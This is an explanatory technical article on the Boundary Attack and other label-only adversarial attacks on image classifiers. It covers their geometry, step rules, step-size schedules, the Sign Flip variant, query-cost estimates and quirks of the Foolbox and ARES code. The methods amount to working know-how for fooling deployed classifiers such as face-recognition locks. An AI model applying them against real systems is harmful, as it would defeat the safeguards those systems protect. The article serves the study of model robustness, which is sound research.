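# The Boundary Attack and other random-walk attacks that see only a classifier's label

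## What an attacker can do with only a label

The Boundary Attack is a method for changing an image classifier's answer when the attacker can see only the label the classifier returns. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, then all at the University of Tübingen in Germany, introduced it in December 2017 in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They presented it as the first label-only attack to work on large neural networks trained on photographs. Such attacks matter because a deployed system rarely reveals more than its decision. Someone who holds a photograph up to a face-recognition lock usually learns only whether the door opens.

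### Images as points, labels as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all, each between 0 and 255. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Every possible picture of that size is a point in this space, though the great majority of the points look like television static.

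A classifier assigns a label to every point, usually by computing a score for each label and returning the one with the highest score. The most common version of ImageNet, the standard test for photographs, has 1,000 labels, so a classifier for it divides the space into 1,000 regions, which may have very complicated shapes. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that the model's answer changes. Brendel and colleagues show that VGG-19, an image network, can correctly label a photograph "tiger cat" and then label an almost identical photograph "bus". Geometrically, the cat photograph lies very close to a decision boundary, and a short step in the right direction crosses it. That step is called the perturbation, and it equals the altered image minus the original,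 number by number.

Most of the work on the Boundary Attack measures a perturbation by its L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points. For a perturbation η with N numbers,

L2 distance = √(η₁² + η₂² + … + η_N²), and MSE = (η₁² + η₂² + … + η_N²) / N.

Adding 1 to every number in the 224-pixel image gives an L2 distance of about 388 and a mean squared error (MSE) of exactly 1. Many papers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, which makes the MSE of the same change about 0.000015, so figures from different papers are comparable only after a check of the scale. Neither measure perfectly matches human eyesight. Turning one black pixel bright yellow changes two numbers by 255 and gives an L2 distance of 361, slightly less than that of the uniform change, which nobody would see. Brendel and colleagues compare attacks by the median MSE over a set of test images.

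A query is one input that the attacker sends to the model, together with the answer the model returns. An attack may be untargeted or targeted. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a picture of a bagel. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the picture any label other than "bagel". A targeted attack with "piano" as its target succeeds only if the classifier labels it "piano", which is harder because only one of the many wrong labels counts.

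### Four kinds of attack

Brendel and colleagues sorted attacks by the information the attacker needs. The common term "black-box" is too coarse for this. The glossary of *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to any attacker who can observe only the model's outputs, whether those are a thousand precise scores or a single label.

Gradient-based attacks need the model itself. During training, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The gradient of that loss with respect to the image gives, for each of the image's 150,528 numbers, whether a small increase would make the answer better or worse, and by how much. The attacker changes the numbers in the direction that makes the answer worse. The Fast Gradient Sign Method does this in one step, while the attack of Carlini and Wagner, one of the strongest,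 runs a long optimisation that also keeps the perturbation small. The simple defence in 2017 was gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

Score-based attacks need only the classifier's scores. The attacker estimates the gradient by raising one number in the input by a small amount h, lowering it by h from its original value, and comparing the two scores.

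∂f(x)/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score and eᵢ is the direction that changes only the i-th number. Estimating one full gradient for the 224-pixel image would take two queries per number, or 301,056 queries, and Li and colleagues note that the inventors of this approach needed several further techniques to make it practical on ImageNet. A defender could disrupt the estimate by adding randomness to the model. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units of the network, so two queries with the same image return slightly different scores, and this noise hides the tiny difference the attacker wants to measure.

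Transfer attacks need no access to the model's internals, but they need data similar to its training data. The attacker trains a substitute model on that data, uses gradients to build adversarial examples against it, and sends them to the target. This works because adversarial examples that fool one network often fool another. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios when the attacker uses several substitutes. They also cite a defence by Tramèr and colleagues, who added adversarial examples from several other models to the training data. In a 2017 Kaggle competition, this defence withstood nearly every attack.

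Decision-based attacks need only the final label. Brendel and colleagues listed no standard defence against them, and argued that they could be much more robust than other attacks to gradient masking, randomness and robust training. This was largely a prediction at the time, since they had tested only gradient masking.

Li and colleagues sort attacks into three groups and count transfer attacks as decision-based, because an attacker can train a substitute on labels collected from the target. Brendel and colleagues keep transfer attacks separate because such attacks ordinarily depend on training data. The disagreement is over substitutes trained on the target's labels, which were the closest thing to a general label-only attack before December 2017.

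### What counts as success

An attacker who sees only a label must still decide which labels count as success. Brendel and colleagues call this rule the adversarial criterion, and it can be any function that takes the model's answer and returns yes or no. In an untargeted attack, the label must differ from the original. In a targeted attack, it must be a specific label, such as "piano". If the model returns a ranked list, the criterion could be that the correct label is missing from the top five. For a speech recogniser, it could be that the transcript contains more than a certain share of wrong words.

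An input can satisfy the criterion without the model making a mistake. If the attacker starts from a clear photograph of a piano, the label "piano" is correct and the photograph still meets the targeted criterion. It is useless as an adversarial example only because it looks nothing like the bagel. The criterion also need not be smooth or differentiable, whereas a gradient-based attack would need it to be. The Boundary Attack needs only a starting input that satisfies the criterion, which is usually trivial to find.

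### Label-only attacks before December 2017

The early work dealt with spam filters. Brendel and colleagues name three papers on linear and related classifiers as earlier decision-based attacks, but one of them, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), does not fit the description. It models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and assumes that the adversary knows all the filter's parameters. The adversary can therefore compute its best move without sending queries.

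Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and let the attacker query the filter instead. Their attacker has one spam message, one legitimate message, and a test account that shows whether the filter blocks a given email, and wants to find a message that passes while differing as little as possible from the spammer's ideal text.

For a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold, they proved that the attacker can do this efficiently. When features are continuous, the attacker changes the spam message into the legitimate one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. A binary search on that feature's value then finds a point almost exactly on the boundary. From this point the attacker shifts each of the other features in turn until the label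 flips again, and the size of the shift gives that feature's weight relative to the first. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, which the attacker can now identify.

Features that are only present or absent, such as words, are harder. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They therefore gave up on learning the weights and used an algorithm that starts from a message that already passes the filter and moves it towards the ideal spam. At each step it undoes one change, or swaps two changes for one, as long as the message still passes. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes from the ideal spam. The Boundary Attack later used much the same approach on images, with random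 steps instead of word swaps.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median run took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words available to the attacker, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. Typical solutions changed 10 to 34 words and had an adversarial cost within 17% of the minimum. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that mattered, which made up 16.3% of runs for one filter and 27.6% for the other.

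Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers with two regions, one of which is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose the attacker wants to leave the convex region while keeping the sum of the absolute changes to the features (the L1 distance) as small as possible. With N features, the points within a given L1 distance of the original form a shape with 2N corners, each of which changes a single feature. If every corner still has the unwanted label, convexity guarantees that the whole shape has it too, so the attacker must make a larger change. If one corner escapes, the attacker has found a smaller change that works. A binary search over the distance approaches the minimum, with at most 2N queries per round.

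The L2 distance behaves quite differently. Nelson and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum L2 distance needs at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((N − 2)/2)

queries. Take the small grey images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, where N = 784, and ask only for a perturbation at most twice as large as necessary (ε = 1). The bound comes to more than 10⁴⁸ queries. If instead the region that the attacker wants to enter is convex, a method based on a random walk inside that region does work, but its cost grows roughly as N⁵, which for the same digits is about 3 × 10¹⁴ before constants.

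These are worst cases over all convex regions, and a neural network's regions need not be convex. The theorem therefore does not rule out an L2 attack that works on a real network with few queries, but it does mean that anyone who wanted one in 2017 had to give up the guarantee.

The remaining approach made no assumption about the shape of the regions. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model without the target's training data. The attacker collects a small set of inputs, queries the target for their labels, and trains the substitute on them. The substitute's Jacobian (the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) gives the directions in which its output changes fastest. The attacker moves the old inputs in those directions to create new ones, queries the target for their labels, and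 trains the substitute again. After several rounds, the substitute's boundaries roughly follow the target's, and an ordinary gradient-based attack on the substitute produces examples to send to the target.

The substitute method worked well on the problems where its inventors tried it. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), a model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. But Wiyatno and colleagues report that the tests used handwritten digits and traffic signs, and Brendel and colleagues thought this mattered. One handwritten 7 looks much like another, so a modest number of synthetic images can cover the class. Photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and background, so a substitute has far more to learn from each label. Li and colleagues add that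 the method does poorly in targeted attacks.

There were two reasons for the gap. The algorithms with proofs relied on linear or convex regions, which deep networks do not have. The substitute method could in principle handle any model, but nobody had shown it working on natural images, even the tiny ones in CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues pointed out this lack of evidence but did not claim that the method fails on such images.

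### Why random noise is a poor search method

An obvious label-only attack is to pick a random direction, add more and more noise in that direction until the label changes, and then use binary search to find the smallest amount that changes it. Brendel and colleagues mention this attack but dismiss it because its perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks.

Suppose that the nearest decision boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the original image. The best possible attack moves straight towards it and travels a distance r. A random direction in N dimensions is almost at right angles to the best one, so each unit travelled typically gains only about 1/√N of a unit towards the boundary. An attacker who moves in a random direction therefore has to travel about r√N. For the 224-pixel image, that is 388 times the minimum distance, or about 150,000 times the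 minimum MSE. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it.

Trying more random directions helps little. The gain towards the boundary is approximately normally distributed across random directions, with standard deviation 1/√N, so the best of a million directions is fewer than five standard deviations out and still needs a perturbation about 80 times larger than the minimum. The chance that a single random direction comes within a factor of ten of the minimum is below one in 10³⁰⁰. The exact figures will differ for an actual network, because real boundaries curve and pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, but neither effect seems likely to make the method work.

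Part of the trouble is that the queries used to test one direction don't help choose the next. The Boundary Attack also takes random steps, but each one starts where the last successful step ended. The attack begins at an image that is far from the original and already meets the criterion.

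## How the Boundary Attack takes one step

The Boundary Attack keeps one current image, which always satisfies the adversarial criterion. To take a step, it makes a slightly altered copy that lies a little closer to the original image and sends the copy to the model. If the copy's label still meets the criterion, the copy becomes the current image. If not, the attack discards it and makes another. Brendel and colleagues say the method's efficiency depends crucially on the proposal distribution, the probability distribution from which the attack draws each change.

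### Choosing where to start

In an untargeted attack, the program draws every number in the image at random between 0 and 255, with all values equally likely, and queries the model. If the model returns the original label, the program draws again. One or two tries are usually enough, because a classifier is unlikely to label random noise as a tiger cat.

Random noise is far from any photograph. A random value between 0 and 255 differs from mid-grey by about 74 (root mean square), and from any other value by more. For a 224×224 colour image, the L2 distance from the noise to the original is therefore at least about 28,600.

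Static is of little use in a targeted attack, because the model would have to give it the target label, such as "piano". Brendel and colleagues start from any image that the model already assigns to the target class. In one of their examples, the attack starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moves towards a photograph of a tiger cat, while the model keeps labelling the image "Dalmatian". Li and colleagues restate the algorithm so that it starts from uniform noise that already has the target label. Finding such noise would probably take far too many draws for most of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

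The attack uses fewer queries if it moves from the static to the boundary before it starts walking. Every point on the straight line between the starting image and the original is a blend of the two, and somewhere along the line the label changes. A binary search finds the change by querying the midpoint, keeping the half that has a successful image at one end and an unsuccessful one at the other, and repeating. Ten queries locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. A walk that gets 1% closer with each accepted step needs 69 accepted steps to halve the distance, which the binary search can do with one query.

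Brendel and colleagues don't mention a binary search in their paper. Foolbox, the software library that contains their own implementation, does something similar by default. It blends the original with increasing amounts of uniform noise, in up to 1,000 steps, until the model misclassifies the blend. This can take many more queries than a binary search, but it finds the crossing nearest the original, to the precision of the steps. If the line enters and leaves the region several times, a binary search may find a crossing further out.

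The starting point seems to have little effect on the final result. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, and every run ended at one of two perturbations of similar size. One image is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the walk does not get stuck at arbitrary points.

### Three constraints on a step

Let d be the L2 distance between the current image and the original. The step s is the list of changes that turns the current image into the next candidate. Brendel and colleagues impose three constraints.

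1. Every number in the candidate must lie between 0 and 255.
2. The length of the step must be a fixed fraction of the distance: ‖s‖ = δ · d.
3. The step must reduce the distance by a smaller fixed fraction: d − d_new = ε · d.

Here δ sets the length of the random step, and ε sets how far the attack then tries to move toward the original image. Both are fractions of the current distance to the original, so the steps shrink as the image gets closer. With δ = 0.1, the random step has length 2,860 when the distance is 28,600, and length 4 when the distance is 40. The attack also adjusts δ and ε as it runs.

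Many steps satisfy all three constraints. Brendel and colleagues had no information about which directions were promising, so they wanted to draw from the maximum-entropy distribution over these steps, which here makes every permitted step equally likely.

The Boundary Attack paper says only that this distribution is difficult to sample from in practice. The difficulty must come from the limits on pixel values, because the other two constraints are easy to satisfy exactly. The points at distance δd from the current image form a sphere, and the points at distance (1 − ε)d from the original form another. The two spheres meet in a ring, which in 150,528 dimensions is a sphere with one dimension fewer, and a program can easily pick a random point on it.

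The pixel limits rule out nearly all of the ring. Suppose that 1,000 numbers in the current image are already at 0 or 255, as they might be in a photograph with a white sky or deep shadows. A random step pushes about half of them out of range, and the chance that it keeps all 1,000 in range is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A program that picked random points from the ring and discarded invalid ones would effectively never find a valid one. Brendel and colleagues therefore used a faster procedure that satisfies the constraints approximately.

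### Distance or squared distance

Algorithm 1, the paper's summary of the method, mistakenly defines d as the squared L2 distance. This doesn't change the attack's goal, since the image with the smallest squared distance also has the smallest distance. But anyone coding the attack from the paper will find d in constraints 2 and 3 too, where the squared distance makes no sense.

If the current image is at distance 40 from the original and δ = 0.1, the squared distance is 1,600 and constraint 2 would require a step of length 160. That step would land at least 120 from the original, so constraint 3 could never hold. The step's size relative to the distance would also depend on the pixel units. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the same image is at distance 0.157, its squared distance is 0.0246, and the required step is 1.6% of the distance. With the plain distance, δ = 0.1 gives a step of 10% of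 the distance in any units. The open-source attack library ARES uses the plain distance for this step.

### The step itself, with numbers

The practical procedure has a sideways part, which Brendel and colleagues call the orthogonal perturbation, followed by a source step.

The program first draws a random number for every pixel value from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It rescales the list so that its length as a vector is δd, where d is the current image's distance from the original, and adds it to the current image. The new point is slightly too far from the original, so the program pulls it straight back to distance d, which completes the orthogonal step. In the source step, the program moves the point a distance εd straight towards the original. During both steps, it clips any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 255 to 255.

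This example sets the distance to 40, δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.01, and ignores clipping for now. The only two directions that matter are the line from the original through the current image and the random sideways direction.

| Stage | Along the line | Sideways | Distance to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| After adding noise of length 4 | 40 | 4 | 40.2 |
| After the pull back to the sphere | 39.80 | 3.98 | 40 |
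| After the source step of 0.4 | 39.40 | 3.94 | 39.6 |

The noise increases the distance to √(40² + 4²) = 40.2, by Pythagoras's theorem. The pull back divides both coordinates by √(1 + δ²) = 1.005, and the source step multiplies them by 1 − ε = 0.99. The whole move has length 3.99, close to the required 4, so constraint 2 almost holds exactly.

The table treats the noise as perfectly sideways, which a Gaussian draw is not. Part of it points along the line, but in many dimensions that part is tiny. For the 224-pixel image it is typically 4/388, or about 0.01, so the distance after the noise is 40.2 give or take 0.01. For a handwritten digit with 784 numbers it is about 0.14, which is no longer negligible next to a source step of 0.4. ARES avoids the problem by subtracting the part along the line before rescaling the noise. (Its variable names are a trap, because the one called `orthogonal_step`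 holds the size of the source step.)

Clipping also brings the candidate slightly closer to the original image, because the original's values are all within the valid range. ARES corrects for this by shortening the source step. If clipping has already reduced the distance from 40 to 39.9, the source step is 0.3 instead of 0.4, and the candidate still ends at 39.6. If clipping has reduced the distance below 39.6, the source step is zero. The source step cannot create out-of-range values, because a blend of two valid images is always valid.

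Brendel and colleagues say that constraint 2 holds approximately when δ and ε are small and the input has many dimensions. It also needs ε to be well below δ. Foolbox starts both at 0.01, so at distance 40 the sideways part and the source step are each about 0.4 long. The whole move is then about 0.56 long, about 41% more than constraint 2 allows. This does not harm the attack, because it keeps or rejects each candidate based on the model's answer.

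The sideways part makes progress possible. An image right on the boundary cannot move straight towards the original, because the original lies on the other side and the label would flip at once. A sideways move may give the image some room to move closer, which the source step then uses up. Fractions as large as those in the table work only while the image is well inside the region, and near the boundary the attack has to use much smaller ones.

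### Keeping or discarding the candidate

The attack now queries the model with the candidate. If the returned label satisfies the criterion, the candidate at distance 39.6 becomes the current image. If it doesn't, the current image stays at distance 40 and the next step starts with fresh noise. Brendel and colleagues describe this as rejection sampling, which means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample from and discarding the draws that fail a test, in this case the check on the model's label. The minimal version of the algorithm uses one query per step. The full version also queries the model after the sideways part, before the source step, and uses the additional answers to adjust δ and ε.

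The starting image satisfies the criterion, and the attack replaces the current image only with one that a query has shown to satisfy it, so the current image always does. The current image also never moves farther from the original. An attacker can therefore stop after any number of queries and have the closest adversarial example found so far, although its difference from the original may still be plainly visible if the attacker stops early.

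The guarantee applies only to the exact numbers that the model received. Because the image is very close to the boundary, saving it in a format that rounds those numbers can move it back across. A model that adds randomness to its answers can also give the same image a different label the next time.

The attack is also easy to stop and restart, because it needs to store only the current image and the two step sizes. The older version of Foolbox described in *Decision-based attacks* lets the user continue an earlier attack, supply a particular starting image, or start from the result of a different attack, so the walk can shrink a perturbation that another method found.

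Gradient-based attacks generally go the other way, starting at the original image, which the model labels correctly, and pushing it outwards until the label changes. Stopping such an attack too soon leaves an image that the model still labels correctly. Brendel and colleagues say that starting from a large perturbation and reducing it "inverts the logic of essentially all previous adversarial attacks". One earlier exception is Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, which also worked this way.

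Starting from a misclassified image and moving toward the original suits an attacker who sees only labels. Images close to the original all get the same label, so queries there don't show which way to go. Near the boundary, the label depends on the direction of the step, so the attacker learns from each query whether that direction was a good one. A gradient-based attacker can start at the original because the gradient there already gives a useful direction.

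### A variant that limits the largest change

The steps so far reduce the L2 distance. Much of the work on robustness uses the L∞ distance instead, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. An L∞ limit of 8 allows each number to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

*Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a label-only attack for the L∞ measure. Strong L∞ perturbations often change nearly every number in the image by the full amount allowed, so the attack mainly has to choose whether each number goes up or down. A test on CIFAR-10 supports this. Random perturbations that used the full amount everywhere succeeded in 43.0% of untargeted attacks, against 18.2% for random perturbations drawn from all those permitted.

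The Sign Flip Attack starts from an image that satisfies the criterion and uses a binary search to bring it close to the boundary. Each iteration then takes two queries.

To shrink the perturbation, the attack randomly raises or lowers the change to every number by 1, then caps every change at 19. A number that was 20 levels above the original moves to 21 or 19 levels above it, and ends at 19 either way. The attack then queries the model and keeps the result if it still satisfies the criterion.

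To flip signs, it picks about one number in a thousand and reverses its change, so that a number 19 levels above the original becomes 19 levels below. It queries the model again and keeps or discards the result by the same rule.

The shrinking half corresponds closely to the Boundary Attack's source step, and the flipping half to its orthogonal step. Apart from clipping, a flip does not affect the L∞ or L2 distance, because the size of each change stays the same.

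Shrinking alone fails quickly. In a targeted test on 100 ImageNet images, every accepted shrinking step lowered the model's probability for the target label, as expected, since the image was moving closer to a clear picture of something else. Accepted flips sometimes raised that probability, which allowed more shrinking. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels, the full attack succeeded on 95.4% of images in untargeted attacks with 2,000 queries and on 99.4% in targeted attacks with 10,000. Without the flips, the success rates fell to 9.1% and 0.2%.

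Chen and colleagues explain the flips by supposing that there is some good perturbation whose signs already partly agree with those of the current one, and that the flips gradually increase the agreement. They prove that once the signs agree more often than not, a random flip is more likely to reduce the agreement than to raise it, so the improvement has to come from using the model's answers to reject many of the harmful flips. They then plot the agreement during several attacks, and it rises clearly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they built each "good" perturbation by starting a gradient-based attack from the Sign Flip Attack's own final result, and almost any walk ends closer to its own end point than it started. The comparison with and without flips is much better evidence that the flips work, though it doesn't show why.

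In the same CIFAR-10 tests, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 40.2% of images untargeted and 47.5% targeted. However, it ran in its original form, which reduces the L2 distance, while the test scored the L∞ distance. HopSkipJump is a fairer comparison because it has an L∞ version. It estimates the direction of the gradient from labels, and it succeeded on 87.1% of images untargeted and 86.9% targeted. On ImageNet, in untargeted attacks against ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries allowed, the Sign Flip Attack succeeded on 98.2% of images and HopSkipJump on 96.1%. Their successful attacks took a median of 1,288 and 2,883 queries, respectively. In targeted attacks with 100,000 queries, the Sign Flip Attack succeeded on 99.3% and HopSkipJump on 84.5%.

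*RobustBlack* (2024), an evaluation of black-box attacks against recent defences, notes that the Sign Flip Attack may do less well under the L2 distance. It also lists the attack's dependence on a good starting image as a weakness, and says that such an image can be hard to get. Chen and colleagues say that a starting image is easy to find, since any image with a different label (or with the target label) will do. Both can be right if a poor starting image is easy to find but means more queries later.

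## How the step sizes adapt and why progress is slow

The number of accepted steps needed to reduce the distance by a given factor depends only on ε, the fraction of the remaining distance that each step removes. Cutting the distance a hundredfold takes 458 accepted steps at ε = 0.01, since 0.99⁴⁵⁸ is about 0.01, and about 4,600 at ε = 0.001. Larger steps fail more often, however, and a rejected candidate uses as many queries as an accepted one. The step sizes that work also change during the run. Early on, the attack may be able to remove 1% of the distance per step, while near the end a step of that size almost always crosses the boundary. The attack therefore has to keep adjusting δ and ε, using only the labels it receives.

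### The 50% rule

Brendel and colleagues set δ by the success rate of the orthogonal steps alone. The attack adds a source step only when an orthogonal step still meets the criterion, and it sets ε by the success rate of these source steps.

The attack compares the success rate of its orthogonal steps with 50%. If the current image lies on a boundary that is flat nearby, each short sideways step that lands on the adversarial side has an opposite step of the same length that lands on the other side. Random sampling is equally likely to produce either one, so about half of the steps succeed.

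About half of sideways steps stay adversarial where the boundary is nearly flat, but the success rate falls if the boundary bends within the length of the step. If the adversarial region is narrow and the current image is at its tip, a long sideways step leaves the region in almost any direction, and the success rate falls well below half. A shorter step covers a smaller piece of the boundary, which is closer to flat, so the rate rises again. The attack therefore reduces the sideways step size δ if the success rate is much lower than 50%, and increases it if the rate is close to 50% or higher. It increases δ even at 50% because a tiny step would also succeed about half the time but would barely move the image.

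Brendel and colleagues took the idea from trust-region optimisation methods. Such a method replaces a complicated function with a simple approximation that it uses only within a certain radius. After each step, it compares the actual improvement with the predicted one, then widens the radius if the prediction was good and narrows it if the prediction was poor. In the Boundary Attack, the approximation is a flat boundary, the radius is δ, and the prediction is that half of the sideways steps stay adversarial. The attack borrows only the way of adjusting the radius. It still draws its directions at random, whereas a trust-region method also uses its approximation to choose the direction of the step.

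The attack lowers ε if too few source steps succeed and raises it if too many do. The paper doesn't give thresholds, so the details depend on the code. Foolbox multiplies or divides the step sizes by 1.5. ARES, which the attack's inventors did not write, has explicit thresholds. It is meant to double both step sizes if more than 50% of the last 100 orthogonal tests succeeded, and halve them if fewer than 20% did. It is then meant to do the same for the source step alone, using the last 30 source tests. However, the published code never seems to store the test results, so the adjustment would never run. The length of the orthogonal step also stays at half the current distance by default. This is worth checking before using ARES to compare attacks.

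### When the attack stops

Brendel and colleagues treat the attack as converged when ε approaches zero. Foolbox stops when the source step falls below 0.0000001 of the distance, which takes 29 more reductions than increases from the starting value of 0.01. It also stops after 25,000 steps, regardless of ε. At one or two queries per step, the attack then uses far fewer queries than the 1.2 million that Brendel and colleagues counted for a converged run on ImageNet, so anyone who compares attacks using the defaults may be measuring an unfinished one. An older version of Foolbox allowed 5,000 iterations with up to 25 trial directions each, or at most 125,000 in total.

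A tiny ε means that the attack can no longer find steps that work, but a closer adversarial example may still exist. The walk may have reached a point that is closest only within its own neighbourhood, as probably happened when ten runs on one image ended at two different perturbations. Li and colleagues point out that random walks have no convergence guarantee, and contrast them with later attacks that treat the search as an optimisation problem. The inventors' original code ran an extra check before declaring convergence, but the current Foolbox version doesn't.

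### A schedule for short runs

The 50% rule needs many queries to work well. Estimating a 50% success rate from ten tests gives a standard error of 16 percentage points, and even 100 tests leave an error of 5 points. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed 1,000 queries per image, enough for at most ten batches of 100.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, ran into this problem with the Boundary Attack. Below 15,000 queries, they found the success statistics very noisy, and the original adjustment made the attack worse. They thought that Brendel and colleagues had designed it to reach near-zero perturbations eventually, while they themselves wanted as much progress as possible early on. Their own schedule keeps no success rates:

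1. The orthogonal step starts at 0.05 of the distance and the source step at 0.002, instead of 0.01 for both.
2. The attack counts how many candidates in a row have failed, and as the count rises, it shrinks both step sizes towards zero.
3. After a success, both return to their starting values.
4. After 50 failures in a row, they also return to their starting values, in case the attack is stuck.

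This schedule reacts after a single failure, whereas the original reacts only after a batch of tests. Brunner and colleagues report that the new starting values made candidates more likely to succeed and that the attack got stuck less often. The 50-failure reset still happened often with ordinary Gaussian noise, but rarely with smoother noise patterns.

Brunner and colleagues note that resetting the step sizes to their starting values after every success becomes inefficient after about 10,000 queries. By then the useful steps are much smaller than the starting values, so after each success the attack wastes queries on steps that are far too long until failures shrink them again. They suggest partly restoring the original rule at that stage, or gradually lowering the starting values.

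Their plain Boundary Attack did better than earlier papers had reported. They name both the step settings and their way of choosing the starting image as possible reasons, but they did not test the two separately, so it is hard to say how much the schedule helped.

### Why the steps must be so small

A flat boundary is enough to explain the slow progress. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It starts from a condition that Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) derived for a related label-only attack in *SurFree*. They justify assuming a flat boundary by citing experiments in which the boundaries of deep networks were smooth and only slightly curved.

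Let the image have n numbers, and let the current image lie exactly on the boundary, at distance d from the original. Let θ be the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal, which is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing into the adversarial region. If θ is zero, the current image is the point on the boundary closest to the original. If θ is large, another point on the boundary is much closer. The shortest distance from the original to the boundary is r = d · cos θ.

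The attack takes an orthogonal step of length δd, and only the part of this step along the normal affects the label. Because the step is at right angles to the perturbation, even the best direction would have only a fraction sin θ of its length along the normal. For a random direction, the fraction is about sin θ · g/√n, where g is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The same factor of 1/√n makes adding noise in a single random direction inefficient. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, attribute this factor to the concentration of a high-dimensional sphere's mass around its equator.

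The rest of the move works against the attacker. Pulling the image back to distance d shrinks the perturbation by a fraction of about δ²/2, and the source step shrinks it by a further ε. Both push the image towards the original, and so towards the wrong side of the boundary, by (ε + δ²/2) · d · cos θ in total. The candidate survives if the sideways gain is at least this large. Dividing both sides by d · cos θ gives

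δ · tan θ · g/√n ≥ ε + δ²/2.

The published condition of Maho and colleagues reduces to this when the steps are small.

For the 224-pixel image, √n is 388. At an angle of 45°, tan θ = 1, and with Foolbox's starting values of δ = ε = 0.01, a candidate survives only if g is at least 390. Because g is a standard normal draw, it exceeds 5 less than once in a million tries, so practically no candidate would survive. With δ at 0.003 and ε at 0.0000047, the threshold for g is only about 1.2, which it exceeds roughly 12% of the time.

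These last values are close to the best possible ones. For a given ε, the requirement on g is weakest when δ = √(2ε), and it then becomes g ≥ √(2εn)/tan θ. Maho and colleagues arrive at the same pairing of sideways and inward movement by minimising their own condition. The attacker still has to choose ε. A larger value gains more from each success but makes successes rarer. The product of the two, which is the average progress per query, is greatest at

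ε ≈ 0.7 · tan²θ / n,

when about 12% of candidates survive. Progress then averages 0.083 · tan²θ / n of the current distance per query. At 45°, getting 1% closer to the original takes about 2,100 accepted steps and 18,000 queries.

The condition also explains why Brunner and colleagues had more success with their starting values. Dividing it by δ shows that tan θ · g/√n must be at least ε/δ + δ/2, which is about 1 for Foolbox's values and 0.065 for theirs. A random direction meets the lower threshold far more often. Their δ of 0.05 is also close to 0.063, the value that minimizes the threshold when ε is 0.002.

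Brendel and colleagues write that the boundary typically becomes "flatter" as the attack approaches the original, so ε has to shrink. They probably mean that the boundary becomes closer to perpendicular to the line from the current point to the original, not that it becomes less curved. In the calculation above, the boundary has no curvature, and ε still has to shrink because θ does. When θ reaches zero, tan θ is also zero and no sideways direction helps, which Maho and colleagues prove for a boundary with no curvature.

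### Queries grow in proportion to the number of pixels

The best ε is proportional to 1/n, so an image with twice as many numbers needs twice as many queries to get equally close. The angle also changes as the image approaches the original, because tan²θ = d²/r² − 1. Adding up the progress over a walk that begins far away gives about

6n · ln[d² / (d² − r²)]

queries to reach distance d. The table applies this formula to three common image sizes.

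| Image | n | Queries to reach twice the minimum distance | Queries to reach 1.1 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 1,400 | 8,300 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 5,300 | 32,000 |
| 224-pixel photograph | 150,528 | 260,000 | 1.6 million |

Getting the photograph to ten times its minimum distance would take only about 9,000 queries. The attack spends most of its queries at the end, when θ is small and each accepted step barely reduces the distance. If ε always had its best value, it would fall to Foolbox's stopping threshold when θ was about 8° and the photograph was 1% above its minimum distance.

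The totals are rough. The formula assumes that every candidate starts exactly on the boundary, but an accepted step usually leaves the image slightly inside the adversarial region, which makes the next step easier. The actual walk should therefore need fewer queries, probably by a small constant factor. But the formula also assumes the best step sizes from the start, while the real attack has to find them, and real boundaries are not flat over long distances. The 1.2 million queries that Brendel and colleagues measured are of the same order as the bottom row, but with errors in both directions the agreement is partly luck. The total grows in proportion to n whatever the exact constant is.

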